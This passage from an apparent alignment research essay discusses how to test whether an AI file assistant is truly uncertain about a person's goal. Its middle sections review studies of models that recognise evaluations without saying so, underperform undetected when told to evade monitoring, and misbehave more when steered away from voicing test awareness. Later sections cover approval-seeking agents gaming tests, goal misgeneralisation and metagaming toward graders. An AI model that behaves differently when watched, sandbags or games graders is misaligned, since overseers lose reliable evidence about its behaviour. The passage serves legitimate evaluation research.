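However, an agent can pass without matching an ideal observer, because, as Lippl and colleagues point out, probabilistic reasoning doesn't require optimal behaviour. A person who has only crossed city streets may misjudge the speed of cars on a country road because their prior is wrong, but still combine that prior correctly with what they see. Chess involves no chance, they also note, yet players rely on probabilities because they can't calculate every line of play. Lippl and colleagues therefore look for consistency, which the standard arguments for probability theory also support. Those arguments show that an agent that violates the axioms of probability is inconsistent, whether or not its beliefs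 match the world.

An agent's consistency can be tested even when its thresholds are wrong. With equal stakes and a penalty of 1, the file assistant should start asking when its confidence in the likelier goal falls below 0.9. Suppose it starts only below 0.8. An answer is worth 2 at that point, so the assistant acts as if the penalty were 2. If the stakes then triple, an ideal assistant would start asking below 0.967, and this one should start below 0.933. If it does, it is weighing the answer against the penalty, though it overrates the penalty. If it still starts only below 0.8, it is following a fixed rule about confidence.

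The objection does succeed against any sharp boundary, because source invariance and probabilistic transfer both come in degrees. An agent might show the whole pattern for familiar goals and only part of it for unusual ones. Reporting the range of goals and payoffs over which the pattern holds would then be more informative than giving a single verdict.

### Correct behaviour without an explicit posterior

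Another objection is that internal evidence is unnecessary. If an agent asks, waits and defers correctly in every case, it may not matter whether anything inside it resembles a posterior.

An agent that behaved correctly in every case would meet all the theory's requirements, but researchers can observe only some cases, and a lookup table could behave correctly in those. Finding a posterior that fits the agent's choices on one task is also weak evidence. Lippl and colleagues cite Abraham Wald's 1947 theorem that any decision rule fits some probabilistic model unless it is suboptimal in every possible state of the world.

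The objection is right that the posterior need not be explicit. Lippl and colleagues describe someone who estimates a car's speed from a measurement and the usual speed on that road, using a number a that grows as they trust the measurement less:

estimate = (a / (1 + a)) · usual speed + (1 / (1 + a)) · measurement.

The person can follow this rule without knowing any probability theory, yet it gives exactly the same answer as Bayes' rule would if the prior and the measurement error were normal, with variances 1 and a. Likewise, a tally of tags could count as the file assistant's uncertainty if the same tally governed asking, holding and deferring. The intervention on spread requires only that some internal quantity play this role. That quantity can be distributed across many units and need not be labelled or easy to read.

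### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that recognises a test could behave like a genuinely uncertain one until the test ends. The change-of-goal test is the most vulnerable to this, because an approval-seeking agent passes the other four anyway. Suppose the software reports archived files as deleted, but the agent suspects that researchers will read the session's logs. Its best way to win the researchers' approval is then to archive the files, as the person wants.

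In the worked example, an assistant with a fixed aim has a 0.1 chance of passing this test. That chance would rise if the assistant recognised more of the tests. At 0.5, the probability of genuine uncertainty after passing all five tests would be 61 per cent instead of 87. At 0.8, it would be about 50 per cent. More tests of the other kinds wouldn't help tell an assistant with a fixed aim from a genuinely uncertain one, because both pass those equally often.

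#### How well models recognise tests

Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use when someone asks them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each transcript. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than that company's older ones, so later models may do better still.

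The wording of the questions mattered a great deal. On one set of coding tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never identified a test when asked about the motive behind the request, but usually did when asked where the transcript came from. The study measured only whether models can recognise a test when prompted, not whether they think about this unprompted or act on it.

Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results that the UK AI Security Institute obtained for two Claude models:

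| Model | Identified the test when asked afterwards (%) | Mentioned it unprompted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5 | 2.3 |

The newer model recognised tests far more often but mentioned them less. A researcher who searched only the models' written reasoning for suspicion would have wrongly concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

Detecting a model's suspicion that it is being tested from its activations is not yet a reliable alternative. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried to predict the sign from earlier activations, using ten linear probes and two other families of methods built on the original model. None consistently did better than chance.

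The sign may be part of the problem. When the prompt reminded the model of its trained identity, the sign appeared on 99.7 per cent of questions from a multiple-choice exam, but on only 0.2 per cent of scenarios designed to tempt an agent into misconduct. The original model had mentioned being evaluated in 13.5 per cent of those scenarios. The retrained model may therefore have recognised some tests without producing the sign, which would make the detection methods look worse than they are.

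Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a gap like the one between goals that can be decoded from a model and goals that affect its decisions. In six open models, a linear probe could distinguish test prompts from real conversations, but its readings barely correlated with whether the model mentioned being tested. Yet the models they steered along the probe's direction mentioned it more.

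#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap (a difference in how readily they complied in different settings) above 1 per cent, and a study in which stated awareness had a limited effect on behaviour. However, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from stating that it was being tested, and the model became more likely to engage in misconduct in some scenarios that offered the opportunity.

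The problem is more serious for the most capable models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the limits on what its alignment tests can show. It also reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when told to evade monitoring. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, which tested Astra independently, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment. Anthropic likewise calls the rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 significant and "not always verbalized". In separate work on a model late in reinforcement learning, OpenAI struggled to establish even whether the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation or in training.

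Given this evidence, it would be optimistic to assume that a capable approval-seeker has only a 0.1 chance of passing the change-of-goal test. The actual chance is unknown, because an agent that recognises a test may not decide to act on that knowledge.

A researcher could estimate how much recognising a test affects the agent's behaviour by making the same test more or less recognisable. Suppose the file assistant archives tagged batches in 95 per cent of the swapped-report sessions it would identify as tests, but in only 40 per cent of those it would take for real work. Its good behaviour would then depend heavily on recognising the test. If the two rates were equal, there would be less reason to worry, though the agent might have hidden its suspicion when asked to classify the sessions. The researcher could also place the test among genuine requests, after backing up every file.

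The intervention on spread is harder to fake because an agent that doesn't know someone has edited its activations can't choose to respond as the researcher hopes. This makes the intervention stronger evidence that the belief affects action, but it doesn't show whether the agent is pursuing the person's goal or their approval.

### Uncertainty about a proxy

An agent can also pass all five tests because it has learned to be uncertain about the wrong thing. Suppose that, in training, the person always ended by telling the assistant to archive or delete the batch, and this instruction always matched what they wanted. The assistant had to infer the instruction before it arrived. Training would reward an assistant that aimed to fulfil the final instruction just as much as one that aimed to fulfil the person's goal.

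The final instruction is then a proxy, which stands in for the real goal but matches it only under certain conditions. Safety researchers call the resulting failure goal misgeneralisation, because the agent pursues the wrong aim in situations where the two no longer match. Before the instruction arrives, an assistant that pursues the proxy has the same posterior as one that pursues the goal. It also asks questions when the answers are valuable, responds to a wider posterior, ignores approval and uses storage renewals.

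The assistant is genuinely uncertain about its objective, since its ranking of outcomes depends on something it doesn't know. But the unknown is what the person will finally say, so once they have said it, the assistant has no reason to ask anything more. This resembles an agent whose prior excludes the true goal, except that training introduced the error rather than a designer.

To expose the proxy, a researcher has to create a case in which following the instruction and pursuing the goal lead to different actions. They might first show the assistant a record in which 5 per cent of final instructions were slips that people later corrected. A person then tags one file "keep", which raises the odds in favour of archiving the batch to 21 to 1, but ends with "delete". Someone who wants the batch deleted is 19 times as likely to give this instruction as someone who wants it archived, so the odds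 fall to 21 to 19, a probability of about 0.525. With equal stakes, an answer is worth 4.75, so an assistant that pursues the goal should ask the person to confirm, whereas one that pursues the final instruction deletes the batch at once.

The same session tests the probe better than any session in which the instruction and the goal agree. The reading for "archive" should be near 0.525 if the posterior is over the person's goal, and near 0 if it is over the final instruction. A probe trained only on sessions where the goal and the instruction matched could score equally well in either case.

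Another test is to lock files so that deletion is less rewarding. Only an assistant that pursues the final instruction then gains by asking leading questions that favour archiving.

No fixed set of tests can exclude every proxy. An assistant might aim at whatever the account holder says, what most people in the training data wanted, or what the system that scores its work rewards. Language models have already shown behaviour close to the last of these, which OpenAI calls metagaming. In metagaming, a model reasons about how a response will be graded, rewarded or monitored instead of only about the intended task. An agent that asked questions to find out what the grader rewards could show well-calibrated, decision-relevant uncertainty about the grader's criteria rather than the person's goal.

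Training can only favour a proxy that earned about as much reward as the real goal, which leaves fewer proxies to check. If the designers use simulated people whose goals they set, they can make each likely proxy fail in some sessions. They might include mistaken instructions, misleading tags, people who approve of everything and other people using the same account, while still rewarding the assistant according to the true goal. An assistant that always obeyed the last instruction would then lose reward whenever that instruction was mistaken.
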